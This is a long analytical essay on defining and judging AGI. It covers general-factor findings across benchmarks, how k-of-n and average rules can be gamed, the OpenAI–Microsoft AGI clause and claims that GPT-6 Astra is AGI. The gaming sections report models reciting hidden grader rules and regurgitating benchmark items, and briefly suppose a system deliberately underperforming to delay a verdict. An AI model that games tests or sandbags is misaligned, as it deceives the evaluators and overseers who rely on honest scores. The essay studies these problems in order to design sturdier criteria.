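The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Members of a species, for example, resemble one another because of shared ancestry and interbreeding, even if no single trait occurs in all of them. One cause can also have different effects, as when flu gives one person a fever and another only a cough. On this view, differences in symptoms between patients don't count against a diagnosis. But someone has to identify what holds the cluster together, and nobody has found a single cause for depression.

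Network theorists such as the psychologist Denny Borsboom say that the symptoms may sustain one another without a common cause. Insomnia causes fatigue, which makes it harder to concentrate at work, and worrying about work keeps the person awake. Patients can enter this loop at different points and have different symptoms but still be caught in the same kind of process.

A third reply is to replace the yes-or-no label with a continuous severity score. This avoids treating people just above and just below a cutoff as different in kind. However, a total score hides which symptoms a person has as thoroughly as a label does. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* recommends analysing specific symptoms instead. Galatzer-Levy and Bryant preferred to group people by how they respond to trauma over time. As The Psychologist describes their proposal, some people cope well, some struggle and then recover,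 and others develop lasting symptoms.

Boyd's reply seems the most promising for today's language models because they have a plausible shared cause. Developers train them in similar ways on overlapping data, and a larger model usually does better at many things at once. The network reply fits some abilities, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' argument that poor memory holds back other work. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics with no long-term memory storage, so those two can't depend on each other very closely. A continuous score can't replace the label when a contract or law has to trigger something.

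If a shared cause drives most abilities, models that do well on one test should tend to do well on the others. Researchers have checked this many times.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor to explain this. Researchers look for such a factor by finding the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people this combination typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

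For language models the share is usually higher. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) compared 591 models on twelve tests and found that scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average of 0.73. Ruan and colleagues' *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that three components accounted for about 97% of the variation among 77 models, and that the first accounted for most of it.

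Later studies used newer models and different tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 163 tasks. It could predict a new model's scores on 112 unseen tasks to within seven percentage points on average from the model's answers to 16 questions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten standard benchmarks before adding its own tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026 that included tests of paid professional work.

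| Source | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the leading factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | Almost 70% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, including some at several settings | 12 | 79% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the studies used different methods and sets of models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and estimates for missing scores. But every study found one dominant factor.

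Epoch AI, a research organisation, turns this pattern into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale so that the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that the index compares models only with one another. It therefore can't establish by itself that a model has reached a human standard. A narrow model can also score low even if it excels in its own field.

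#### Better at everything, or just newer

Benchmark scores could be correlated because AI models have improved at many separate tasks over the same period. Similarly, the quality of cameras, screens and batteries is strongly correlated across all the phones ever sold because all three have improved over the past twenty years, although different engineers worked on each. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations between benchmark scores, because such models differ on almost any task.

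Removing the time trend weakens the general factor but doesn't eliminate it. In Krakauer's data, its share of the variation falls from 90% to 77%. Zhu looked only at the variation the tests have in common and found a drop from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true drop could be from zero to about 33 points. This adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because training has improved.

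Model size explains some of the rest. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of results appeared to be a proxy for size. This is a problem for Kearns, who wants to measure separate capabilities, but it gives Boyd's reply some support, because size is the kind of shared cause that could make a cluster of abilities occur together.

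Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want all of the abilities. Benchmark results look much the same in both worlds.

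Epoch AI found a hint that abilities don't have to improve together. In its analysis of benchmark scores, a weak second component distinguished several of Anthropic's Claude models, which were unusually good at acting as agents for their overall level but unusually weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, which suggests that gains there didn't fully carry over to mathematics. The evidence is slight because the component was only borderline significant.

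Zhu also found a little structure beyond the main factor. An average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation in results on a test of economic work, while three factors explained 81%. Using three factors had no advantage with a different family of prediction methods.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening as models specialise. In one analysis, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. But the later group contained only four models, and Zhu's much larger 2026 sample still has one dominant factor.

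Why the systems that pass resemble each other affects how long a definition will last. If the resemblance has a deep cause, the next system to pass will probably share it, but if it depends on developers' choices, a developer could stop investing in vision and produce a system that passes with a new profile.

#### What a single factor would do to the rule

If one factor determined every score exactly, all systems would meet the criteria in the same order, from the easiest to the hardest. Only three of the 56 profiles allowed by "eight of ten" could then occur, those with the easiest eight, the easiest nine or all ten. Every passing system would share the same eight abilities, although the rule doesn't specify which eight. The choice of k would therefore matter less for what passing systems share, though it could still affect when they pass.

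Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two come from different categories. If half of all systems meet each of two criteria, and the underlying scores follow a bell curve with about that correlation, a system that meets one criterion has roughly a three-in-four chance of meeting the other, compared with one in two if the abilities were unrelated. About a quarter of the systems that meet one criterion would still lack the other, so passing systems could differ.

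### Why a general factor doesn't make a model even

Here are three more imaginary systems, with the usual cutoff of 70.

| System | Language | Mathematics | Planning | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 70 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Larch | 80 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Maple | 90 | 80 | 60 | 30 |

Every pair of abilities is perfectly correlated, and one factor explains all of the variation, yet each system scores 60 points lower on memory than on language. A correlation is calculated from how far each system is above or below the average for a test, so it ignores whether that average is 80 or 20. A general factor describes differences between systems, so it can't show whether the abilities within one system are uneven.

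Larch and Maple both pass an "any two" rule, and they have the same two abilities and the same two gaps. An evaluator who inferred from the correlations that Maple must be good at planning and memory would be wrong about both.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that several AI systems had broadly the same relative strengths and weaknesses, though their overall levels of ability differed. Their strongest abilities included language, social understanding and knowledge of facts, and their weakest included planning actions and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight).

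Haznitrama and colleagues found both a strong general factor and large gaps. In one test, a model searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen those it has ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as images, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description. The text contained no new information, and the model could see its earlier moves in both versions. People did about equally well with text and images. These models date from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the result shows that a model can rank highly overall and still do poorly on a simple version of a task.

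*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) explains that a factor analysis can't detect an ability if no benchmark tests it or if models hardly differ on it. If every model scored zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the scores wouldn't vary, so they couldn't correlate with anything and memory would drop out of the analysis. Every model would still fail an all-of rule that included memory.

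Comparing models with people exposes gaps that comparing models with each other can miss. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, places human scores alongside those of AI models. According to the post, some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both. A general factor in people may therefore be made up of different strengths than a general factor in models.

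A panel can publish the full profile of each system that passes and list the criteria that all of them met. If every system that has passed an "eight of ten" rule has met the same seven criteria, the panel could make those seven core requirements for later systems. It should first check whether the systems came from the same developer or were trained in similar ways, because a system built differently might pass with a different set.

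## How each rule can be gamed

Even after a panel has settled its criteria and its rule, some people may have a stake in the verdict. A developer usually wants its system declared AGI when the label raises its valuation, wins it a prize or releases it from a contract, and declared not AGI when the label brings audits or safety duties. The same company can want a yes for its investors and a no for its regulator at the same time. A prize sponsor, or anyone else who has to pay out on a yes, gains from a late verdict, and so does a rival that hopes to reach AGI first.

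Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from each verdict, who certifies it and who can revise it. Profiting from a definition doesn't make its author wrong, but people have reason to be suspicious when a company writes the safety standard that regulates it, however good the technical content is.

The rule affects how much interference it takes to change a verdict. If a system meets $m$ criteria, it needs $k - m$ more to pass a k-of-n rule. Somebody who wants to stop a system that already passes has to knock out $m - k + 1$ of its criteria. With ten criteria:

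| Rule | Extra passes needed by a system that meets seven | Failures needed to stop a system that meets all ten |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 3 | 1 |
| At least eight | 1 | 3 |
| Any one | 0 | 10 |

An all-of rule is therefore the hardest to pass dishonestly and the easiest to block.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI, and until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, according to Fortune (2025). Declaring AGI would have let OpenAI end or renegotiate those rights, so OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, stood to lose.

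Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Windows Central relayed a report that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring it based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at "most" economically valuable work, and programming is only one kind. Microsoft could have sued for bad faith, but the case might have taken years. Some Microsoft executives had reportedly doubted the contract's AGI clause from the start but accepted it because the company was behind in AI.

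A report in The Information made the $100 billion profit test public in December 2024. According to the key passage, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors could receive. Judging whether systems could generate profits they had not yet made requires a forecast, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have had opposite reasons to skew it.

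Accounts differ on how this test fitted with the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an extra condition, which would make the definition an all-of rule with two criteria. OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, so the profit criterion would have delayed a declaration of AGI for years, whatever its systems could do. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, describes the test as an alternative, so meeting either test would have been enough. The reported talk of declaring AGI over a coding agent makes more sense on this reading, since no coding agent was close to $100 billion in profit. The companies never published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether it required both tests or only one.

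In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would end after 2030 anyway.

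| Period | Who decided | What a yes would have ended | Who gained from a yes | Who gained from a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft's rights to later technology | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, then the panel | Microsoft's exclusivity, revenue share and research access | OpenAI | Microsoft, on balance |
| Since April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms | Neither | Neither |

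Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft would have lost on balance if OpenAI declared AGI, but it would also have gained a little. The declaration would have lifted limits on how much computing Microsoft could use to pursue AGI itself with OpenAI's technology. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so some of what it lost in payments would have come back to it as a shareholder.

The panel protected Microsoft if OpenAI declared AGI too early, but not if it declared AGI too late. The panel would act only after OpenAI had made a declaration, and nothing in the announcement allowed Microsoft or the panel to raise the question first. This hardly mattered in this contract, because OpenAI had little reason to wait. It would matter a great deal if declaring AGI brought safety duties, because the developer would then have a reason to delay.

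Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already dismissed a company awarding itself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", The Decoder reported. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved hadn't changed, but two months later they dropped the trigger. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The rate stayed at 20% of revenue, with a cap on the total, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

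Siegler sums up the change as a date replacing the clause. Neither company can game a date, but a date doesn't depend on what the technology can do. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era, a remark that could have started a legal dispute a year earlier. When a reporter asked if this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement, according to Huxiu.

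Aguilera Briones cautions that the companies gave no reasons and could have had many commercial ones, so it doesn't follow that they found the trigger unworkable. He also points out that the companies could renegotiate the definition between themselves, whereas a government that had borrowed it for a law would have had no say in the changes.

### Getting to k, and blocking the last criterion

A developer that wants its system to qualify early under "any eight of ten" can ignore the two hardest criteria and focus on the rest. It can train on material that closely resembles the tests. It can also try to change the list. If its system is strong at programming, it might suggest replacing "programming" with web development, data analysis and debugging, which turns one pass into three. The same thing can happen innocently, as it did with Elm's memory, so the suggestion won't necessarily look suspicious.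 Lobbying to lower a cutoff is even harder to notice. A system that meets seven criteria and scores 66 on an eighth would qualify if the cutoff for that criterion dropped from 70 to 65.

A company can game a rule without changing the list by pooling the results of several models. Suppose it has four models, and each meets two of the ten criteria, with no overlap. None of them is close to general, but the company can truthfully announce that its AI meets eight criteria.

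Someone who wants a late verdict under an all-of rule has an easier job, because one unmet criterion is enough. It could be:

- **out of date**, such as a test that depends on a contest nobody runs any more, like the Loebner Prize
- **physical**, so that a system that does every kind of office work has to wait for a robot
- **untestable**, such as "genuine understanding" with no agreed way to detect it
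- **never tested**, because the test is expensive or the developer won't give anyone access.

A developer could also make its system underperform on purpose. But most of these ways to game a rule require no deception, and people can defend each extra criterion as caution. Marcus and Brundage removed the physical tasks from their list partly so that their bet wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. For each remaining item, a drafter can ask what event would show that a system had met it, and who would pay for that event.

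### Raising an average

Under an average, points from any criterion count, so a developer can raise the score on the easiest criteria and leave a weakness unfixed. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily this could be done on leaderboards. For each model, it calculates the smallest number of tasks the developer would have to train on to put that model in first place. It assumes that training on a task gives a perfect score on that task and leaves all other scores unchanged, which favors a developer trying to game the ranking. The table gives the result for the median model.

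| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Average share of models matched or beaten | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The median is close to a k-of-n rule. To rank first by median on MMLU, a model has to match the best rival's median on at least 29 of the 57 subjects. The average was easier to game than the k-of-n rule on MMLU but slightly harder on BIG-Bench Hard, so the study doesn't show that either is harder to game in general.

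The third method was by far the hardest to game on both, because a model has to overtake other models on many tasks. But it wouldn't work as a threshold for AGI, because the score depends on which other models are in the comparison. A developer could raise its model's score by adding weak models.

In this study, the strategy that takes the least effort is to train on the model's worst subjects, because they have the most room to improve and every subject takes the same effort to train. But improving long-term memory probably takes far more effort than gaining another few points in mathematics, so a developer gaming an AGI average would instead improve what its system is already good at.

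### One budget under three rules

An imaginary system called Aspen scores 80 in writing, 75 in mathematics, 60 in planning and 15 in memory. The cutoff for each ability is 70, and the average rule requires a mean score of 65. Aspen's developer has 30 units of resources for improving these scores. Raising writing or mathematics by one point takes one unit, raising planning by one point takes three, and raising memory by one point takes five.

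| Where the 30 units go | Writing | Mathematics | Planning | Memory | All four | Any three | Average of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 80 | 75 | 60 | 15 | fails | fails | fails (57.5) |
| Planning | 80 | 75 | 70 | 15 | fails | passes | fails (60) |
| Writing and mathematics | 95 | 90 | 60 | 15 | fails | fails | passes (65) |
| Memory | 80 | 75 | 60 | 21 | fails | fails | fails (59) |

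The developer can spend its budget to pass under "any three" or under the average, but it has to know which rule applies before it spends the money. Passing "all four" would cost 305 units, 30 for planning and 275 for memory. If the developer spends the whole budget on memory, its real weakness, it doesn't pass under any of the rules.

Suppose a rival spends its 30 units on delaying one test. Another system, Willow, would score 75 on everything, but nobody ever runs the memory test. Willow can't pass under "all four" but still passes under "any three". Under the average, it passes with 75 if the evaluator leaves memory out, but fails with 56.25 if the evaluator enters a zero. A rival that can't delay the test could try lobbying for missing scores to count as zero.

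### How far benchmark results bend

There is no recorded case of anyone gaming a formal AGI threshold, but benchmarks have been under commercial pressure for years. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that the site had let a few companies test many versions of their models privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in a single month before the release of Llama 4.

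If 27 versions of a model are equally good, the highest-scoring one will still average about two standard deviations above its true level. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking (2026)* puts the expected gain at 32 to 56 points on the Elo scale, which chess also uses, depending on how the evaluation is set up. A model with that gain would be expected to win 55% to 58% of the time against an opponent that is actually its equal.

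The effect on a pass mark can be larger. If a test wrongly passes a system 5% of the time, and a developer can submit 27 versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is 75% ($1 - 0.95^{27}$).

Singh and colleagues also found that raising Arena data from zero to 70% of the training mix lifted a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The models didn't improve as much on outside benchmarks. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its organisers. They disclosed this, and the count of 27 versions doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the site.

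*Benchleaking Is Accelerating (2026)* tested two models on 89 programming tasks, then on the same tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder, which would explain some of the drop.

That explanation doesn't work for another finding. While solving tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that appeared nowhere in its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions for a task that involved harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. It could have guessed these, since choral ranges are fairly standard, but in an earlier experiment Schaeffer and Räuker had edited a task to contradict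 one of the hidden rules, and the model kept following the old rule.

The clearest case is Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. The researchers gave it a problem from HumanEval, a programming test, and let it keep writing after it had answered. It wrote out the next four problems in the test, in order, with their official solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. Over many such runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval. The researchers then rescored four models on 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last.

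| Benchmark | ERNIE's original score | With reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 100.0 | 3.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 98.6 | 14.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.2 | 17.2 |

If these were three criteria, each with a cutoff of 90, the model would meet all of them on its original scores and none on its adjusted scores. The adjustment is harsh, because a model that has memorised a question might have been able to solve it anyway. The model's real ability is probably somewhere between the two sets of scores, but we can't tell where from the scores alone.

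None of this proves that anyone cheated on purpose. *The Benchmark Trap (2026)* describes a subtler practice, in which developers choose training examples that closely resemble a benchmark's tasks, and accepts that widespread misconduct is hard or impossible to prove. Someone drafting a definition doesn't need to prove it, because a memorised test is useless as a criterion whether the questions got into the training data by design or by accident.

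### Defences and what they cost

Keeping the questions secret only partly protects against training on the test. *Benchmark Contamination (2026)* groups the ways to inflate a score according to the defence each one gets around, and finds that a private test set blocks only one of them. An agent with internet access may still find the answers during the test, and the questions stop being secret once a developer has seen them on its own servers. *The Benchmark Ceiling (2026)* argues that a benchmark's score becomes less informative with age and exposure, until most of the information left in it comes from a few hard, unexposed questions. Replacing the questions regularly would counter this, but it makes results harder to compare across years, since a pass in 2028 may be easier or harder than one in 2026. Outsiders also can't check secret questions, though publishing each set after it is retired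 would help.

A core criterion stops a developer from meeting k criteria without an ability that matters. Making memory a core criterion, for example, would keep Aspen from passing "any three" without it. But this also lets a single criterion block the verdict again, so anyone who wants a late verdict can focus on that one test. Core criteria should therefore be those with the cheapest and least disputed tests, even if the drafter cares more about other abilities.

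One-system requirements are meant to prevent pooling, where separate systems each pass part of the list. Metaculus' easier question requires a system integrated enough to, say, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during a game. The bet between Marcus and Brundage bans separate systems for the same reason, and its judges can also decide how general the successful systems are. It is hard to distinguish one system from several now that many products pass each request to whichever model suits it best. A strict reading could reject a product that does everything a user wants.

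For a safety trigger, requiring a single system to meet the threshold can be worse than having no such requirement. A developer could spread the abilities among its models to keep each one just below the threshold, even though a customer could use the models together. The trigger should count the combined abilities of everything the developer makes available.

A rule can stop people from gaming it by leaving a test unrun if it sets a deadline for testing every criterion and states how to count any that are still untested by then. In a safety trigger, an untested dangerous capability should count as present, so that a developer gains nothing by refusing access. For a prize, an untested capability should count as absent, because the contestant is asking for money. Deadlines also cost money, particularly if a test requires building something like a robot kitchen, and rushed testing will lead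 to more mistakes.

Outside testers make it harder for an interested party to choose the result. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that will examine its models from inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. These assessors are looking at alignment and safeguards, but a panel ruling on AGI would need the same provisions. It would also need the power to start an assessment itself, which the OpenAI-Microsoft panel apparently lacked. Testers still depend on the developer for access, and few other organisations have the skills to replace them.

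All of these defences are weaker if someone can adjust the rule after seeing the scores. Before testing, the parties should fix k, the list, the cutoffs, the number of attempts and the software that connects the model to the test. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of questions could vary by 37 percentage points depending on that software alone. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score permanently and allowing each company perhaps three private versions at a time. Developers would lose some freedom to try out unfinished models, a use of private testing that Singh and colleagues accept as legitimate.

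Fixing the rule early also locks in its mistakes, and a criterion that looked sensible in 2020 can be obsolete by 2026. Marcus and Brundage clarified two of their ten tasks after agreeing on the bet, which did no harm because both accepted the changes and no result was at stake yet. A contract can likewise let the parties revise the list at set intervals, with each revision applying only to systems that nobody has tested yet.

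## Judging the claim that AGI has arrived

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that uses ordinary software through the screen, keyboard and mouse, much as a person does. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the launch Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

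AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Within hours, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim. The Next Web (2026) reports that his post mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained Astra. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Huang's interest doesn't make the claim false, but anyone who wants to check it has to supply their own test for AGI.

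### When some results are missing

Nobody has tested Astra directly on several of the abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. A judge therefore needs a procedure that can cope with gaps:

1. Name the definition, with its rule and cutoffs.
2. Name the system, including its version and the software around it.
3. Mark each criterion met, unmet or untested.
4. Apply the rule.

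If the system has met $m$ criteria and $u$ are untested, its final count will be somewhere between $m$ and $m + u$. Under a k-of-n rule, the verdict is

- yes if $m \ge k$
- no if $m + u < k$
- open otherwise.

Suppose the rule is "eight of ten", and a system has met six criteria and failed one, with three untested. It could finish with anything from six to nine, so the verdict is open until the system passes two more criteria or fails two more. In general, if the rule requires $k$ criteria and a system has met $m$ with $u$ untested, an open verdict becomes a yes after $k - m$ more passes or a no after $m + u - k + 1$ more failures.

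If a definition uses an average score, the judge can calculate the average twice, replacing every missing score first with the lowest possible score and then with the highest. The verdict is open only if the system fails with the lowest scores and passes with the highest.

A criterion counts as unmet if the system has failed the test or plainly lacks something the test requires, such as a body. Otherwise, if nobody has run the test, the criterion is untested, even if everyone expects the system to fail. When the question is whether any AI system will pass by a certain date, a criterion that is unmet now could still be met by then.

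### Which Astra took the test

ARC-AGI-3 gives players unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, and most of the difference comes from the software that connects the model to the game.

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The figures for the two newer models come from Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 posts *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

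| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium reasoning effort | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

If a definition required a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would fail with one setup and pass with the other. The adapted setup seems fairer for deciding whether Astra can do the task, because a person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a move ago. The standard setup is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same treatment. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of both versions of Astra on that setup. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results side by side, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

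A limit on cost could also change the result. With the standard setup, Astra's medium-effort run cost about $48,000 and its maximum-effort run about $26,000. The maximum-effort run cost less because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

The surrounding software can matter more than the choice of model. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes an agent system that Nvidia reported had scored 100% on the benchmark's public games in August. Public games are easier to prepare for than the ones ARC Prize keeps private, so the results aren't equivalent. But someone who allowed that kind of software and accepted the public games would have marked the criterion as met before Astra, the model that prompted the claim, came out.

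ARC Prize said it was "not claiming" that Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is an all-of-the-list definition with an endless list, so failing one test would show that a system falls short, but even a perfect score on one test leaves all the other skills untested. Astra did well on efficiency, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures how well a system adapts to new problems and leaves out many other aspects of AGI.

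#### Other results that depend on the fine print

The required success rate can matter as much as the setup. Huxiu reports that Astra can finish 12-hour tasks on its own at a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks at 80%. It would therefore meet a criterion such as "can do a day's work unsupervised" at 50% but not at 80%.

Published scores can also change after the launch. The Next Web reports that Emily Forlini, writing for Fortune, compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed. Astra's published hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. With a cutoff of 3%, Astra would have failed, passed and failed again without any change to the model. A judge should save a dated copy of the evidence.

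Some of OpenAI's most impressive evidence concerned a model other than Astra. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra formalised and checked it. The discovery is therefore evidence of the internal model's ability, and Astra gets credit only for formalising and checking the proof. Crediting Astra with the discovery as well would pool the abilities of two systems, which one-system requirements are meant to prevent.

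### The tests that researchers had already proposed

Since Brockman and Huang hadn't chosen a test, AGI Society compared Astra with the tests researchers had proposed. There are more than a dozen, from Alan Turing's Imitation Game to benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. The society found no generally accepted test for AGI among them.

For the Imitation Game, its table lists only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from Astra's predecessors. Someone judging Astra under a strict one-system rule should mark this test as untested until someone runs it on Astra, even though a new model usually keeps its predecessors' abilities.

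The same is true of the entry for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to produce something its designers can't explain from its design. The test may be too easy for a neural network, because the designers can't fully explain most of the network's output.

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested the Coffee Test, which requires a machine to go into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Astra alone fails because it has no body. Astra connected to a robot is a different system, and somebody would have to run the test on it to find out whether it passes.

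AGI Society also lists results on newer benchmarks, most of them reported by OpenAI. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The scores are still uneven, but the lower ones don't show how far Astra is below a person unless people take the same tests.

The society doesn't say how many of the tests a system should pass, so the comparison can't settle whether AGI has arrived without a rule for that. If passing any one test were enough, AGI would have arrived, and might have arrived before Astra, given the earlier GPT results. If a system had to pass all of them, Astra on its own would fail because of the Coffee Test. Neither verdict would require finishing the other tests.

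### The ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus and Brundage had at least agreed on a rule that required AI to succeed at eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. In the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, the user gleem quotes Marcus's post *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Marcus hoped to see whether Astra could make progress on any of the tasks and wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. He called the post very tentative and accepted that Astra was impressive and probably a real advance.

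*2025 in AI predictions* includes an earlier forecast by Brundage, the bet's optimist, that AI would be "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027, though he gave it "very roughly". The review also covers Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. It rates that prediction correct and says AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

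Marcus's statement that no AI has succeeded could describe ten failed tests or ten tests that nobody has run. Ten failures would make $m + u$ equal to 0 and the verdict no, at least for now. If nobody has run the tests, $m + u$ is 10 and the verdict is open. The second description seems more accurate, because most of the evidence comes from tests of something similar to the task rather than the task itself.

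| Task | Closest evidence | Generous mark |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Little either way | untested |
| Answer questions about a new novel | A "perhaps" at the end of 2025 | met |
| Write biographies without obvious hallucinations | Astra's hallucination rate of 4.2% | untested |
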